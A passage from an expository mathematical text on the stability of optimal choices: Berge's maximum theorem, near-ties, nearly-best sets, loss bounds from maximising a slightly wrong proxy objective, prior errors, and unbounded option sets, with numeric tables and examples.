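| 0.001 | −1 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.001 |

With c = 0.001, the best choice moves across the whole option set as θ changes by 0.002. For someone who knows θ only to within 0.001, this continuous choice is as unpredictable as the discontinuous one in the last row.

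Suppose that changing θ by one unit changes the slope at any x by at most L, and that the slope falls by at least c for each unit increase in x, so that c measures curvature. Then the best choice moves by at most L/c per unit of θ. *ParetoM³* (2026) proves a bound of this type for an algorithm that minimises a weighted combination of several objectives. The algorithm adds a quadratic penalty of strength p. The original objectives can contribute negative curvature of size at most (ρ + 1)L, where ρ is a constant that scales the weighted objectives, so curvature of at least p − (ρ + 1)L remains. This difference is the denominator of the bound on how fast the solution moves as the weights change, so the bound is very weak when p is only slightly larger than (ρ + 1)L.

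Strict concavity alone does not limit how fast the best choice can move, because the curvature can vanish at a point. If the score is θx − x⁴, the best choice is the cube root of θ/4 for θ between −4 and 4. Raising θ from 0 to 0.001 moves the choice by about 0.063, which is 63 times the change in θ. Raising θ from 0 to one millionth moves the choice by about 6,300 times the change in θ.

### Finite option sets and the gap

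With finitely many options, the choice cannot change gradually. Suppose a traveller can take a five-hour bus for 20 euros, a three-hour train for 60 euros or a one-hour flight for 160 euros, and values an hour at θ euros. The total cost of a journey is its price plus θ times its length in hours. The bus is cheapest until θ reaches 20, then the train until θ reaches 50, and then the flight. The choice changes only at these two values of θ, where two options tie.

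At θ = 30 the totals are 170 euros for the bus, 150 for the train and 190 for the flight. The *gap* between the best option and the second best is 20 euros. If the traveller has misjudged each total by less than 10 euros, the train is still the best choice. At θ = 21 the train beats the bus by only 2 euros, so errors of just over a euro in opposite directions can reverse the order.

If the best option's score exceeds the second-best by a gap g, and each score changes by less than g/2, the best option stays best. Its score falls by less than g/2 and every other score rises by less than g/2, so none can reach it. If the options in the running example are only −1 and 1, the gap is 2|θ|, which shrinks to zero as θ approaches the tie at 0.

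On an interval, there is usually no gap between the best score and the rest, because options arbitrarily close to the best one score almost as well. Curvature then limits how far an error can move the choice. Linear problems also have infinitely many options, but they behave more like finite problems because the best option is typically a corner. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) describes the set of all weights that make a given corner optimal. The corner is the only best option exactly when the weights lie in the interior of this set. Errors in the weights therefore don't change the choice until they push the weights to the boundary, where another corner ties. However, an observer can't infer the exact weights from the choice, since all the weights in the set make the same corner optimal.

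### How common are ties?

Exact ties are rare unless something causes them. If θ is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], it equals zero with probability zero. The same holds for linear objectives in general. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* shows that, on a bounded region with flat sides, weights drawn from a probability density give a unique best corner with probability one. For convex functions, Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2010), in *Generic nondegeneracy in convex optimization*, prove that adding almost any linear term leaves at most one minimiser. Cox (2018), in *Almost Sure Uniqueness of a Global Minimum Without Convexity*, gives conditions under which a random objective has a single global minimum with probability one, even if it has many local minima.

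But a unique best option can be only slightly better than the second best. With the uniform distribution above, θ lies within 0.001 of zero with probability 0.001, and then an error of 0.001 can reverse the choice. Near-ties are more common with many options. If 999 options have independent scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best and the second best is 1/1000. In practice, near-ties matter more than exact ties, because they occur with positive probability and measurement error can change the choice just as easily. *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (2024) accordingly assumes uniqueness and treats stability as a separate question.

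The results on the rarity of ties also assume that the weights vary freely, but some ties result from how the objective is built. In models of cell metabolism, where the options are combinations of reaction rates, *Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009) notes that the best option is unique unless the objective is perpendicular to an edge of the option set, so that moving along the edge leaves the score unchanged. An objective that leaves out a feature easily produces such ties, because it gives the same score to any two options that differ only in that feature. In the running example, the objective ignores x when θ = 0. Adding a weight of 0.001 on x, even by mistake, then moves the best choice of x to an extreme.

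A changing parameter can also reach ties even though they are rare. A traveller whose value of time rises from 10 to 60 euros must pass through both ties, although almost every value in between has a unique best journey. In linear problems, the best choice can switch a huge number of times. Istace and colleagues cite a construction by Murty in which varying one parameter divides the optimal value into 2ⁿ straight pieces, where n is the number of variables. With 20 variables, that is more than a million pieces, each with a different best corner.

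### The set of nearly best options

Many of these jumps disappear if we ask which options are nearly best. For a tolerance ε > 0, let S_ε(θ) contain every available option that scores at least v(θ) − ε. In the running example, an option x is nearly best at a positive θ if θx is at least θ − ε, so x must be at least 1 − ε/θ. Salas does the same calculation for options in [0, 1]. With a tolerance of 0.01, the sets on [−1, 1] are:

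| θ | Best options | Options within 0.01 of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.001 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| 0.005 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| 0.01 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| 0.1 | 1 | [0.9, 1] |
| 1 | 1 | [0.99, 1] |

For negative θ the sets are mirror images. As θ rises from zero, the nearly best set contains every option until θ reaches 0.005 and then shrinks continuously, whereas the exact argmax set collapses to one option as soon as θ leaves zero. The nearly best set also includes near-ties that the exact argmax set omits. At θ = 0.001 there is a single best option, but every option scores within 0.002 of it.

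Istace and colleagues prove that in linear programs with a bounded region of options, the set of options scoring within ε of the best depends continuously on the weights in the objective for every positive tolerance ε. Upper hemicontinuity holds even without a tolerance, as in Berge's theorem. For lower hemicontinuity, the difficult case is an option y that scores exactly ε below the best, since a small change in the weights might disqualify it. Mixing y with a little of a best option gives an option close to y that scores slightly higher, so it still qualifies after a small enough change. This argument also works for concave objectives on a fixed compact convex set.

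The nearly best set can change quickly when the tolerance ε is small. In the running example, its lower end is 1 − ε/θ, which moves fastest just after the set starts to shrink, at a rate of 4/ε. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is 400 units of x per unit of θ. *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) quotes a theorem by Rockafellar and Wets about minimising convex functions. Under this theorem, the distance between the nearly best sets of two functions is at most (1 + 4r/ε) times a measure of the distance between the functions, where r is the radius of the region under comparison. A smaller tolerance therefore still gives continuity, but a weaker bound on how fast the set can change.

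A tolerance also gives a best choice to the leader who had none. Suppose the follower may pick any y whose value is within 0.01 of the best, and the leader prepares for the worst of these. For x below −0.01, the worst such y is 0.01/|x|, so the leader's cost is |x| + 0.01/|x|. The lowest cost is 0.2, at x = −0.1, which is well away from the tie. *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (2026) studies the difference between the best and worst results that a follower's nearly best choices could give a leader. It proves that the nearly best set is upper hemicontinuous in the parameter and the tolerance together, and that this difference varies continuously wherever the set is also lower hemicontinuous.

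Tolerance does not remove every jump. If the parameter multiplies the variables in the constraints, Istace and colleagues find that discontinuities can remain for any tolerance. The mixing argument also fails for finite option sets, which contain no mixtures. If the only options are −1 and 1, both are within ε of the best while |θ| is at most ε/2, but one drops out once |θ| exceeds ε/2. The option that was best just before the drop is still available and nearly best, so nobody has to switch at that point.

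In the running example on [−1, 1], someone who insists on the exact maximum of θx has to jump, but someone who accepts nearly best options can choose continuously. One way is to pick θ/c when |θ| is at most c, and otherwise the endpoint with the same sign as θ. This is the choice that the quadratic term led to earlier. Its shortfall in θx from the optimal value is at most c/4, reached at |θ| = c/2. With c = 0.04, the shortfall is at most 0.01, and the choice moves at most 25 units per unit of θ.

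## How much is lost by maximising a slightly wrong objective?

In the running example on [−1, 1], someone who means to maximise 0.001x but maximises −0.001x by mistake chooses −1 instead of 1. This choice is as far as possible from the best one, but its value under the intended objective is only 0.002 below the maximum.

The *true objective* is the one that is meant, and the *proxy* is the imperfect one that someone actually maximises. Let f(x) be the true score of option x and g(x) its proxy score. Let x* be a truly best option, and let y be an option that maximises the proxy. Berge's theorem compares the optimal values f(x*) and g(y), and the choices x* and y. To find out how much the mistake costs, we need the *loss*,

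f(x*) − f(y),

which is the best attainable true score minus the true score of the option that the proxy selects.

The error in a proxy's optimal value is a poor guide to the loss. Suppose options A and B have true scores of 1 and 0. A proxy that scores them 101 and 100 overstates the optimal value by 100 but still selects A, so there is no loss. A proxy that scores them 0 and 1 has the correct optimal value but selects B, so the loss is 1.

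### The 2ε bound

Two objectives are *uniformly close*, to within ε, if their scores differ by at most ε on every option. If the proxy is this close to the true objective, the loss is at most 2ε. The proof is short:

- f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε, because the two scores of y differ by at most ε.
- g(y) ≥ g(x*), because y maximises the proxy.
- g(x*) ≥ f(x*) − ε, because the two scores of x* differ by at most ε.

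Together these give f(y) ≥ f(x*) − 2ε. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* (Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat, 2026) uses the same argument for fitting a statistical model, where a small change in the data slightly changes the function to minimise.

The argument uses only the fact that some option y maximises the proxy, and needs neither continuity nor compactness. If no option does, the chooser can take one whose proxy score is within η of the supremum, and the loss is then at most 2ε + η. *Stable Decision Problems* (Kadane and Chuang, 1976) proves the case η = ε, where the bound is 3ε. If the true objective has no best option, the same bounds hold with the supremum of the true scores in place of f(x*).

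### When the true score leaps

The bound is tight, meaning that no constant smaller than 2 would work. Let the true scores be 1 for A and 0 for B, and the proxy scores 0.5 for A and 0.5 + θ for B.

| θ | Proxy's choice | True score of the choice | Largest error ε | Bound 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | A or B | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | B | 0 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

If the chooser breaks the tie at θ = 0 in favour of B, the loss is exactly 2ε. If they break it in favour of A, the loss is still 1 at every positive θ, while the bound 1 + 2θ approaches 1 as θ approaches 0.

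As θ passes zero, the true score falls from 1 to 0, even though the proxy hardly changes. The proxies on either side of this drop are close to each other, but neither is close to the true objective, because the score each gives A is off by 0.5.

Such a leap can't happen arbitrarily close to the true objective. If two proxies are both within ε of it, their choices both have true scores between f(x*) − 2ε and f(x*), so these scores differ by at most 2ε. A leap of 1 therefore needs at least one proxy with an error of 0.5 or more. The true score may leap as someone improves a proxy step by step, but once every error is below 0.05, further improvements can't change the true score by more than 0.1. The true score of the choice is therefore a continuous function of the proxy at the true objective, though it may be discontinuous elsewhere.

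### Overestimates and underestimates

Errors that all options share do no harm. Adding 100 to every proxy score makes ε large but doesn't change the choice. Errors that differ between options matter more if they are overestimates. The same proof shows that the loss is at most

[f(x*) − g(x*)] + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)].

The first term is how much the proxy underrates the best option, and the second is the most it overrates any option. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a slightly stronger version, in which any good option that the proxy does not underrate much can replace x*.

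Suppose an employer hires whichever of 1,000 applicants has the highest test score. The applicants' true scores lie between 0 and 10, and the best applicant has a true score of 9. Test scores match true scores for everyone except one applicant, whose true score is 2 and whose test score is 9.5. The average error is only 0.0075, but the employer hires this applicant and loses 7 points. If instead the best applicant's test score is correct and all the others are 5 points too low, the average error is almost 5, but the employer still hires the best applicant and loses nothing.

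So the proxy has to be accurate on every option that might score highly on it, including unfamiliar ones. Some writers on AI risk conclude that the danger comes from proxies that are accurate only in familiar cases.

Buckman and colleagues apply the bound to the problem of using a fixed set of past data to choose a *policy*, a rule for what an agent should do in every situation. The usual method estimates each policy's value from the data and picks the policy with the highest estimate. This method can lose a lot if the data leave even one policy's value very uncertain. They argue that this is typical, because there are far more policies than data points and most policies are bad. Some bad policies will then have estimates that are much too high, and the method will probably pick one of them.

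An agent can limit this loss by being pessimistic. Suppose the estimate for each policy x is wrong by at most u(x), and the agent subtracts u(x) from the estimate before comparing policies. The adjusted estimate never overrates a policy, and it underrates the best policy, x*, by at most 2u(x*), so the agent loses at most that much. For example, suppose the estimate for the best policy is wrong by at most 0.01, but the estimates for other policies could be wrong by up to 5. Maximising the plain estimates could lose up to 5.01, while the pessimistic rule loses at most 0.02. However, the pessimistic rule can pass over an excellent policy if there is little data about it.

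### From a small parameter error to uniform closeness

In the setting of Berge's theorem, the true objective is f(x, θ₀) and the proxy is f(x, θ), where θ is close to θ₀. The 2ε bound requires the two objectives to be within ε of each other on every option. If the option set is compact and doesn't depend on the parameter, and f is jointly continuous, this holds for any ε > 0 once θ is close enough to θ₀, so the bound applies.

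Berge's theorem itself gives a quick proof. Consider the problem of finding the option on which the two objectives disagree most, which means maximising

|f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)|

over x. This function is jointly continuous in x and θ, so its optimal value is continuous in θ. At θ = θ₀ the optimal value is zero, since the two objectives are then identical. For any ε > 0, it is therefore at most ε whenever θ is close enough to θ₀, and maximising f(x, θ) then loses at most 2ε.

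Without compactness, the loss can stay large however small the parameter error is. Let the options be the numbers in (0, 1], which exclude 0, and let the score be

0.4x + xθ / (x² + θ²).

The second term is the function from the earlier example, which peaks at 1/2 when x = θ. If the true parameter is θ = 0, the score is 0.4x and the best option is x = 1. If someone uses θ = 0.001 instead, x = 1 scores about 0.401, but options near 0.001 score about 0.5. They choose one of those options, whose true score is close to zero, and lose about 0.4. Using θ = 0.000001 doesn't reduce the loss, because the peak is just as high and only moves closer to 0.

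The option set has to be fixed because the bound compares two scores of the same option. If the parameter also changes the option set, the chosen option may not be available in the true problem. For example, the bread-and-cheese shopper who plans with the old price of bread can't afford the basket she has chosen.

### The size of the option set

A health charity divides B euros between two vaccination programmes. Each euro vaccinates 0.51 children in the first programme and 0.49 in the second, but the charity's proxy swaps the two numbers. The charity therefore spends everything on the second programme, when it should have spent everything on the first.

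| Budget B | Best true score | True score of the choice | Loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 510 | 490 | 20 | 3.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 510,000 | 490,000 | 20,000 | 3.9% |

The error in the weights is the same in each row, but the loss is 0.02B, which grows with the budget B. If the charity spends everything on one programme, the proxy is off by 0.02B, so ε grows with the budget too. The bound 2ε is 0.04B, twice the actual loss.

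Berge's theorem applies to each budget, since the set of ways to divide B euros is compact. But the larger the budget, the more accurate the weights must be to keep the loss below a fixed amount. With a million euros, the loss from swapping the weights is less than one child's vaccination only if the weights differ by less than 0.000001. Small errors in the reward for each period can add up similarly over a long future.

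Whether the absolute or the relative loss matters depends on what the score means. In utility theory, as Stanca (2023) notes in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, the size of a difference in utility has no meaning on its own, because rescaling the utility function can make it as large or small as we like. The charity's absolute loss is meaningful because it counts children, but the percentage depends on where the count starts. If the charity with a million euros counts only vaccinations beyond a target of 480,000, the best score is 30,000 and the chosen option scores 10,000. The loss is still 20,000, but that is now 67% of the best score.

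### How far away the chosen option can be

A small loss puts the chosen option close to the best one only if distant options are clearly worse. Suppose the true score falls by at least (c/2)d² at distance d from the best option, where c is a positive constant. Since the loss is at most 2ε, the distance d of the chosen option satisfies (c/2)d² ≤ 2ε, and therefore

d ≤ 2√(ε/c).

| c | Error ε | Maximum distance |
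|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

With an error of ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02 for both values of c. The choice is within 0.2 of the best option when c = 1, but could be as far as 2 away when c = 0.01. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 reduces the maximum distance by only a factor of 10.

Bounja and colleagues prove this estimate for problems with several best options, where d is the distance to the nearest one. They note that adding a quadratic penalty to the function being minimised guarantees the growth the estimate requires. But this makes only the solution of the penalised problem stable, and the original problem may still be unstable.

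The square root is unavoidable if all we know about the errors is their size. Let the true score be −x²/2, so c = 1 and the best option is 0. The option 0.2 has a true score of −0.02. A proxy that underrates 0 by 0.01 and overrates 0.2 by 0.01 gives both a score of −0.01, so maximising the proxy can select 0.2.

Smoother errors cause much smaller losses. If the proxy is 0.01x − x²/2 on [−1, 1], its error also reaches 0.01, but its maximum is at x = 0.01. The loss is 0.00005, far below the bound of 0.02. The error 0.01x changes slowly from one option to the next, so it hardly affects the comparison between neighbouring options.

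If the true score is flatter near its peak, the estimate is weaker. For the score −x⁴, a loss of at most 2ε puts the choice within the fourth root of 2ε of the peak, which is about 0.38 at ε = 0.01. *On the growth of nonconvex functionals at strict local minimizers* (2024) shows that if the distance from the best choice is always at most a constant times a power of the error, then the score must fall at least as fast as some power of that distance. For uniform errors, this follows from the earlier point about gaps, since errors of half the gap can make a distant option tie with the best. The paper also proves that testing the problem with linear errors is enough.

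### Small errors in a prior

A chooser who is uncertain about the state of the world maximises an expected score, which depends on probabilities as well as scores. The probabilities they hold before seeing the data are called the *prior*. An error in the prior changes the expected score of each option, so it is a kind of error in the objective. *Asymptotic global robustness in bayesian decision theory* treats many problems about wrong priors this way.

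The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If all scores lie between 0 and M, and the prior is within total variation distance t of the true distribution, the expected score of each option is wrong by at most tM. The loss is therefore at most 2tM. With scores from 0 to 100 and t = 0.01, the loss is at most 2.

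When the scores are unbounded, a tiny error in the prior can cause a very large loss. Kadane and Chuang observe that people who state their probabilities and preferences usually mean them only approximately, and hope that the errors won't lead to much worse decisions. They show that this hope can fail when someone guesses an unknown number and loses the square of the error. The best guess is the mean. Suppose the chooser's prior has mean 0, but the true distribution moves a small probability from this prior to a single distant number.

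| Probability moved | Moved to | True best guess | Loss from guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first two rows follow an example in Kadane and Chuang's report, and the last two follow a version that Stanca attributes to them. In the last two rows, the loss grows as the error in the prior shrinks.

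Kadane and Chuang prove that the problem disappears if the unknown number must lie in a compact set. If it lies between −10 and 10, for example, moving a probability of 0.01 shifts the mean by at most 0.2, and the loss is at most 0.04. Stanca proves that if the set of available choices is compact, and their consequences are bounded and vary continuously with the state, then the optimal value is continuous in the prior. If there is only one best choice, that choice is stable too.

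One of Stanca's examples is an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset that pays 1/3 and a risky one whose payoff is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With logarithmic utility, she should put about 71.6% into the risky asset. If there is also a 1% chance that the risky asset pays exactly 1, the best share rises only to about 72.6%.

Data can also help by making extreme values implausible. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, report a theorem by Salinetti for problems where the loss from a decision, multiplied by the likelihood of the data, stays bounded. In these problems, the extra loss from using a slightly wrong prior vanishes as the error shrinks if and only if nearly best decisions can always be found in some bounded region.

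#### Which priors count as close?

Suppose a bridge can hold exactly 10 tonnes, and a driver is certain that her lorry weighs exactly 10 tonnes. Crossing scores 1 if the bridge holds and −100 if it collapses, and waiting scores 0, so she crosses. If the lorry actually weighs 10.001 tonnes, the bridge collapses and she scores 100 less than if she had waited. Her estimate of the weight was off by only 0.001 tonnes, but the total variation distance between her belief and the true distribution was the largest possible, because she gave probability 1 to a weight whose true probability was 0.

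Her belief was almost right in the sense of *weak convergence*. Distributions converge weakly if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges, so moving all the probability a tiny distance counts as a small change. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, study the control of a system whose state the controller can't fully observe. Under mild conditions, the lowest expected cost is continuous in the prior when closeness is measured by total variation, but continuity can fail under weak convergence unless the measurements meet further conditions.

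The difference matters when estimating a prior from samples. As the number of samples of a continuous quantity, such as weight, grows, the observed frequencies converge weakly to the true distribution. But the observed frequencies put all the probability on finitely many values, which have probability zero under the true distribution, so the total variation distance stays at 1 no matter how many samples there are.

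A wrong model of how the system responds to actions is harder to handle. According to *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024), total variation convergence of the models is not enough in general, but continuous convergence is enough. Cotrina and colleagues required the same kind of convergence for approximate objectives.

#### Conclusions after seeing data

A small error in a prior or a model can become a large one when the chooser updates on data. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and each gives the observed data a probability of 0.001. After seeing the data, the chooser still gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. If the first hypothesis instead gave the data a probability of 0.000001, the model would change by less than 0.001, but the chooser would end up giving that hypothesis a probability of only about 0.1%. This happens because Bayes' theorem depends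 on ratios of probabilities, and a small change in a small probability can change a ratio by a large factor.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove that this can happen in a very wide class of problems with continuous data. In one of their examples, two models of a quantity between 0 and 1 are almost identical, and both predict a mean of about 1/2. But for nearly all parameter values, observations in a narrow gap around 1/2 are a billion times less likely under the second model. If the observed value is 1/2, measured more finely than the width of the gap, the first model still gives a mean of 1/2, while the second gives a mean close to 1.

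The 2ε bound still holds if the options are decision rules, each of which specifies an action for every possible observation. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the joint model of states and data is within t of the truth, following the best rule under the model loses at most 2t on average over all possible observations. In the example, the two models differ sharply only if the observation falls in the gap. This is improbable when the gap is narrow, but a chooser who has made such an observation may still lose a great deal.

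One can object that the harmful models are contrived, since they have a gap exactly where the data turned out to be. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the standard way to check a conclusion against a class of priors is to look for the worst prior given the data. They accept that robustness could instead be measured by how often two priors would lead to different conclusions.

They also argue that learning and robustness conflict. In another example, they estimate the probability that a quantity exceeds 3/4. Before any data, the allowed priors give an estimate of at most 0.5. Suppose every model under consideration gives the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. If α = 1, the data are equally likely under every model, so they provide no information and the highest estimate stays at 0.5. It rises to 0.8 for α = 2 and to about 0.99 for α = 10.

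Bayesian conclusions are robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. For example, a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is about 0.91. Miscounting the coins as 100 barely changes this probability. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) notes that extreme sensitivity arises only in the limit of infinitely fine data, and that researchers were still investigating whether coarser data would restore robustness in general.

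## What happens when the set of options is unbounded?

On a compact option set, a small enough error in the parameter makes the proxy uniformly close to the true objective, so the loss is small. The set of all real numbers is closed but unbounded, so this guarantee does not hold there. A proxy can match the true objective exactly on every region anyone has examined, and maximizing it can still lead to a bad option.

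Cotrina and colleagues give a simple example in which the optimal value is infinite under every proxy but zero under the true objective. The options are all the real numbers, the k-th proxy scores option x at |x|/k, and the true objective scores every option at zero.

| Objective | Score of x = 100 | Score of x = 1,000,000 | Supremum |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | infinite |
| k = 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | infinite |
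| k = 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | infinite |
| True objective | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As k grows, each fixed option's score under the kth proxy approaches zero, and the proxies even converge continuously to the true objective. But the supremum of the scores is infinite for every k, so no option is best under any proxy. Accepting nearly best options doesn't help, because every finite score is infinitely far below the supremum.

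This failure is harmless, since all options are equally good under the true objective. It is also easy to notice when maximising |x|/k, because the scores have no upper limit.

### A best option that runs off to infinity

A more serious failure can occur when every proxy has a best option. Let the true objective be

f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x|),

which has a triangular peak of height 1 at x = 0 and is zero beyond −1 and 1. The k-th proxy adds a second peak, of height 2, at x = k:

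gₖ(x) = f(x) + 2 max(0, 1 − |x − k|).

From k = 2 onwards the peaks don't overlap. The proxy's only best option is then x = k, which has a true score of 0, so the loss is 1.

| k | Largest error on [−100, 100] | Largest error anywhere | Proxy's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The proxy matches the true objective exactly on [−100, 100] when k is at least 101. Extending the comparison to [−10,000, 10,000] reveals the second peak for some of these proxies, but not for those with k above 10,000. For every bounded region, all the proxies from some k onwards match the true objective there, but no single k works for every region. Uniform closeness requires one error bound that holds for all options. Here that bound is 2 for every k ≥ 2, so the 2ε bound allows a loss of up to 4.

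Continuous convergence doesn't exclude this failure either. For continuous objectives on the real line, it means only that the largest error on each bounded region goes to zero. Cotrina and colleagues' result that any limit of the approximate best choices is truly best still holds, but it doesn't help here because the choices x = k have no limit.

The example also fits Berge's setting. Let θ = 1/k, so that the second peak is at 1/θ. Now θ can take any value between 0 and 1/2, and θ = 0 stands for the true objective. The objective is jointly continuous, because the second peak is far from any given option when θ is small enough. The option set is the same for every θ. Only compactness fails, and the optimal value jumps from 1 to 2 as soon as θ is positive.

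### Replacing compactness with a condition on scores

An unbounded option set does no harm if the distant options score badly enough. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Berge's Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets*, turn this idea into a precise condition. They work with a cost to minimise. The cost is *K-inf-compact* if, for every compact set K of parameters and every number λ, the following set of pairs is compact:

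{ (θ, x) : θ in K, x in Φ(θ), and the cost of x at θ is at most λ }.

To apply this to a maximisation problem, we treat minus the score as the cost. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2016), in *Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games with Noncompact Action Sets*, call an objective *K-sup-compact* if its negative is K-inf-compact. This means that, for every K and λ, the pairs with θ in K and a score of at least λ form a compact set.

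In metric spaces, there is an equivalent test with two clauses:

- The objective is upper semicontinuous in the option and the parameter together.
- If parameters θₙ approach θ, and options xₙ in Φ(θₙ) all score at least some fixed λ, then some subsequence of the xₙ converges to an option in Φ(θ).

The second clause prevents options from running off to infinity while keeping a decent score.

For example, let the options be all the real numbers and the score be −|x − θ|, so the best choice is x = θ. If θ can be any real number, the pairs (θ, x) that score at least −1 form an unbounded diagonal strip, which is not compact. But if θ lies between 0 and 1, only options between −1 and 2 can score at least −1. K-sup-compactness requires such sets of pairs to be compact only when θ is restricted to a compact set, so this objective is K-sup-compact.

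In the later paper with Voorneveld, Feinberg and colleagues prove the extended maximum theorem. Its version for maximisation problems on metric spaces assumes that the objective is jointly continuous and K-sup-compact, and that the option set is nonempty for every θ and lower hemicontinuous in θ. Under these assumptions, the optimal value is continuous, and the argmax set is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous.

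These are the same conclusions as in Berge's theorem, but the option sets no longer have to be compact or upper hemicontinuous. Berge's theorem is a special case, because a continuous objective is K-sup-compact if the option sets are compact and upper hemicontinuous.

The earlier proof that the value cannot suddenly fall still works, because it did not use compactness. To see why the value cannot suddenly rise, suppose that parameters θₙ approach θ₀ but each optimal value v(θₙ) exceeds v(θ₀) by at least some ε > 0. Let xₙ be a best option at θₙ. Each xₙ scores at least v(θ₀) + ε at θₙ, so by the second clause some subsequence converges to an option x in Φ(θ₀). By the first clause, x scores at least v(θ₀) + ε at θ₀, which is impossible because v(θ₀) is the highest score available there.

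Upper hemicontinuity is unnecessary because new options that appear far away don't affect the result if they score low enough. In the earlier example of an option set that is not upper hemicontinuous, the options are 0 and 1/θ for positive θ, and only 0 at θ = 0. If the score is −|x|, the option 1/θ scores −1/θ, which is very low when θ is small. The extended theorem applies, and 0 is always the best choice.

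*Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (2025) uses both Berge's original theorem and the extended one to prove continuity in a problem where a question can have infinitely many answers.

### Which clause does the runaway peak break?

The runaway peak satisfies the first clause because its objective is continuous, but it violates the second. If θₙ = 1/n and xₙ = n, the parameters θₙ approach zero and every option xₙ scores 2, but no subsequence of the options 2, 3, 4, … converges.

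The true objective in that example also breaks the second clause on its own, because every option scores at least 0, however distant it is. This does not matter, because a local condition due to Bonnans and Shapiro, discussed in *Continuity of Minima* (Feinberg and Kasyanov, 2014), needs only one score level λ and one compact set C. For every θ close enough to θ₀, some option must score at least λ, and all options that do must lie in C.

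One of Feinberg and Kasyanov's examples, restated as a maximisation, is the score max(0, 1 − |x − θ|), the same triangular peak as before except that it moves with θ. Take λ = 1/2. When θ is within 1/2 of zero, every option that scores at least 1/2 lies in [−1, 1], and the distant options all score 0, which is below λ. The other parts of Bonnans and Shapiro's condition also hold, so the value and the choice are stable.

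For the runaway peak, no such C exists. No option scores more than 1 under the true objective, so λ can be at most 1. But then x = k scores more than λ under the k-th proxy, so C would have to contain every sufficiently large k, which is impossible for a bounded set.

Feinberg and Kasyanov show that K-inf-compactness can hold where the local condition fails, and vice versa, and they prove a theorem that covers both cases.

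The loss from maximising a proxy can grow without limit even when distant options score badly under the true objective. Let the true objective be 1 − |x|. The k-th proxy adds a triangular peak of height k + 1 at x = k, again with a base of width 2. The proxy then has its maximum of 2 at x = k, where the true score is 1 − k. The true maximum is 1, so the loss is k. At k = 1,000, the proxy equals the true objective on [−999, 999], but maximising it gives a loss of 1,000. At k = 1,000,000, that region is about a thousand times as wide, and the loss is 1,000,000.

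Each of these proxies is harmless far enough out, since its scores also eventually fall without limit, but the distance at which this happens grows with k. Feinberg and colleagues report a similar counterexample by Luque-Vásquez and Hernández-Lerma, in which the costs satisfy the compactness condition at each parameter separately, yet the lowest cost still jumps. Preventing this requires a single distance beyond which options score badly under every nearby proxy.

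This also gives a bound on the loss. Suppose the proxy g is within ε of the true objective f on some region C that contains a truly best option x*, and every option outside C has a proxy score below f(x*) − ε. Since g(x*) is at least f(x*) − ε, any option that maximizes g must lie in C. By the earlier argument, the loss is then at most 2ε. The true scores outside C don't matter, so someone who knows only the proxy scores there can still check the condition on those options. But they have to check it for all of them, since sampling a few could miss a narrow peak.

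We can meet the condition by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance. If we subtract 0.01|x| from the first runaway peak, the option 0 still scores 1, while x = k scores 2 − 0.01k. Once k exceeds 100, the best choice is 0. A penalty works only if it grows faster than the mistaken scores, so this one would fail if the second peak had height k instead of 2. A penalty also lowers the score of any distant option that really is good.

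### Ordering stock without an upper limit

In some problems, costs act as a penalty of this kind. In *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control*, Feinberg (2016) considers a shop with no upper limit on how much of a product it can order. The cost consists of a fixed fee for placing an order, a price for each unit, and the expected cost of having too much or too little stock when customers arrive.

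Suppose the fee is 15 euros and each unit costs 2 euros. Demand is equally likely to be 10 or 20 units. Each unit left over costs the shop 1 euro, and each missing unit costs it 7 euros. If the shop starts with no stock, its expected costs are:

| Units ordered | Fee and purchase | Leftover or missing stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 105 | 105 |
| 10 | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| 20 | 55 | 5 | 60 |
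| 30 | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 2,015 | 985 | 3,000 |

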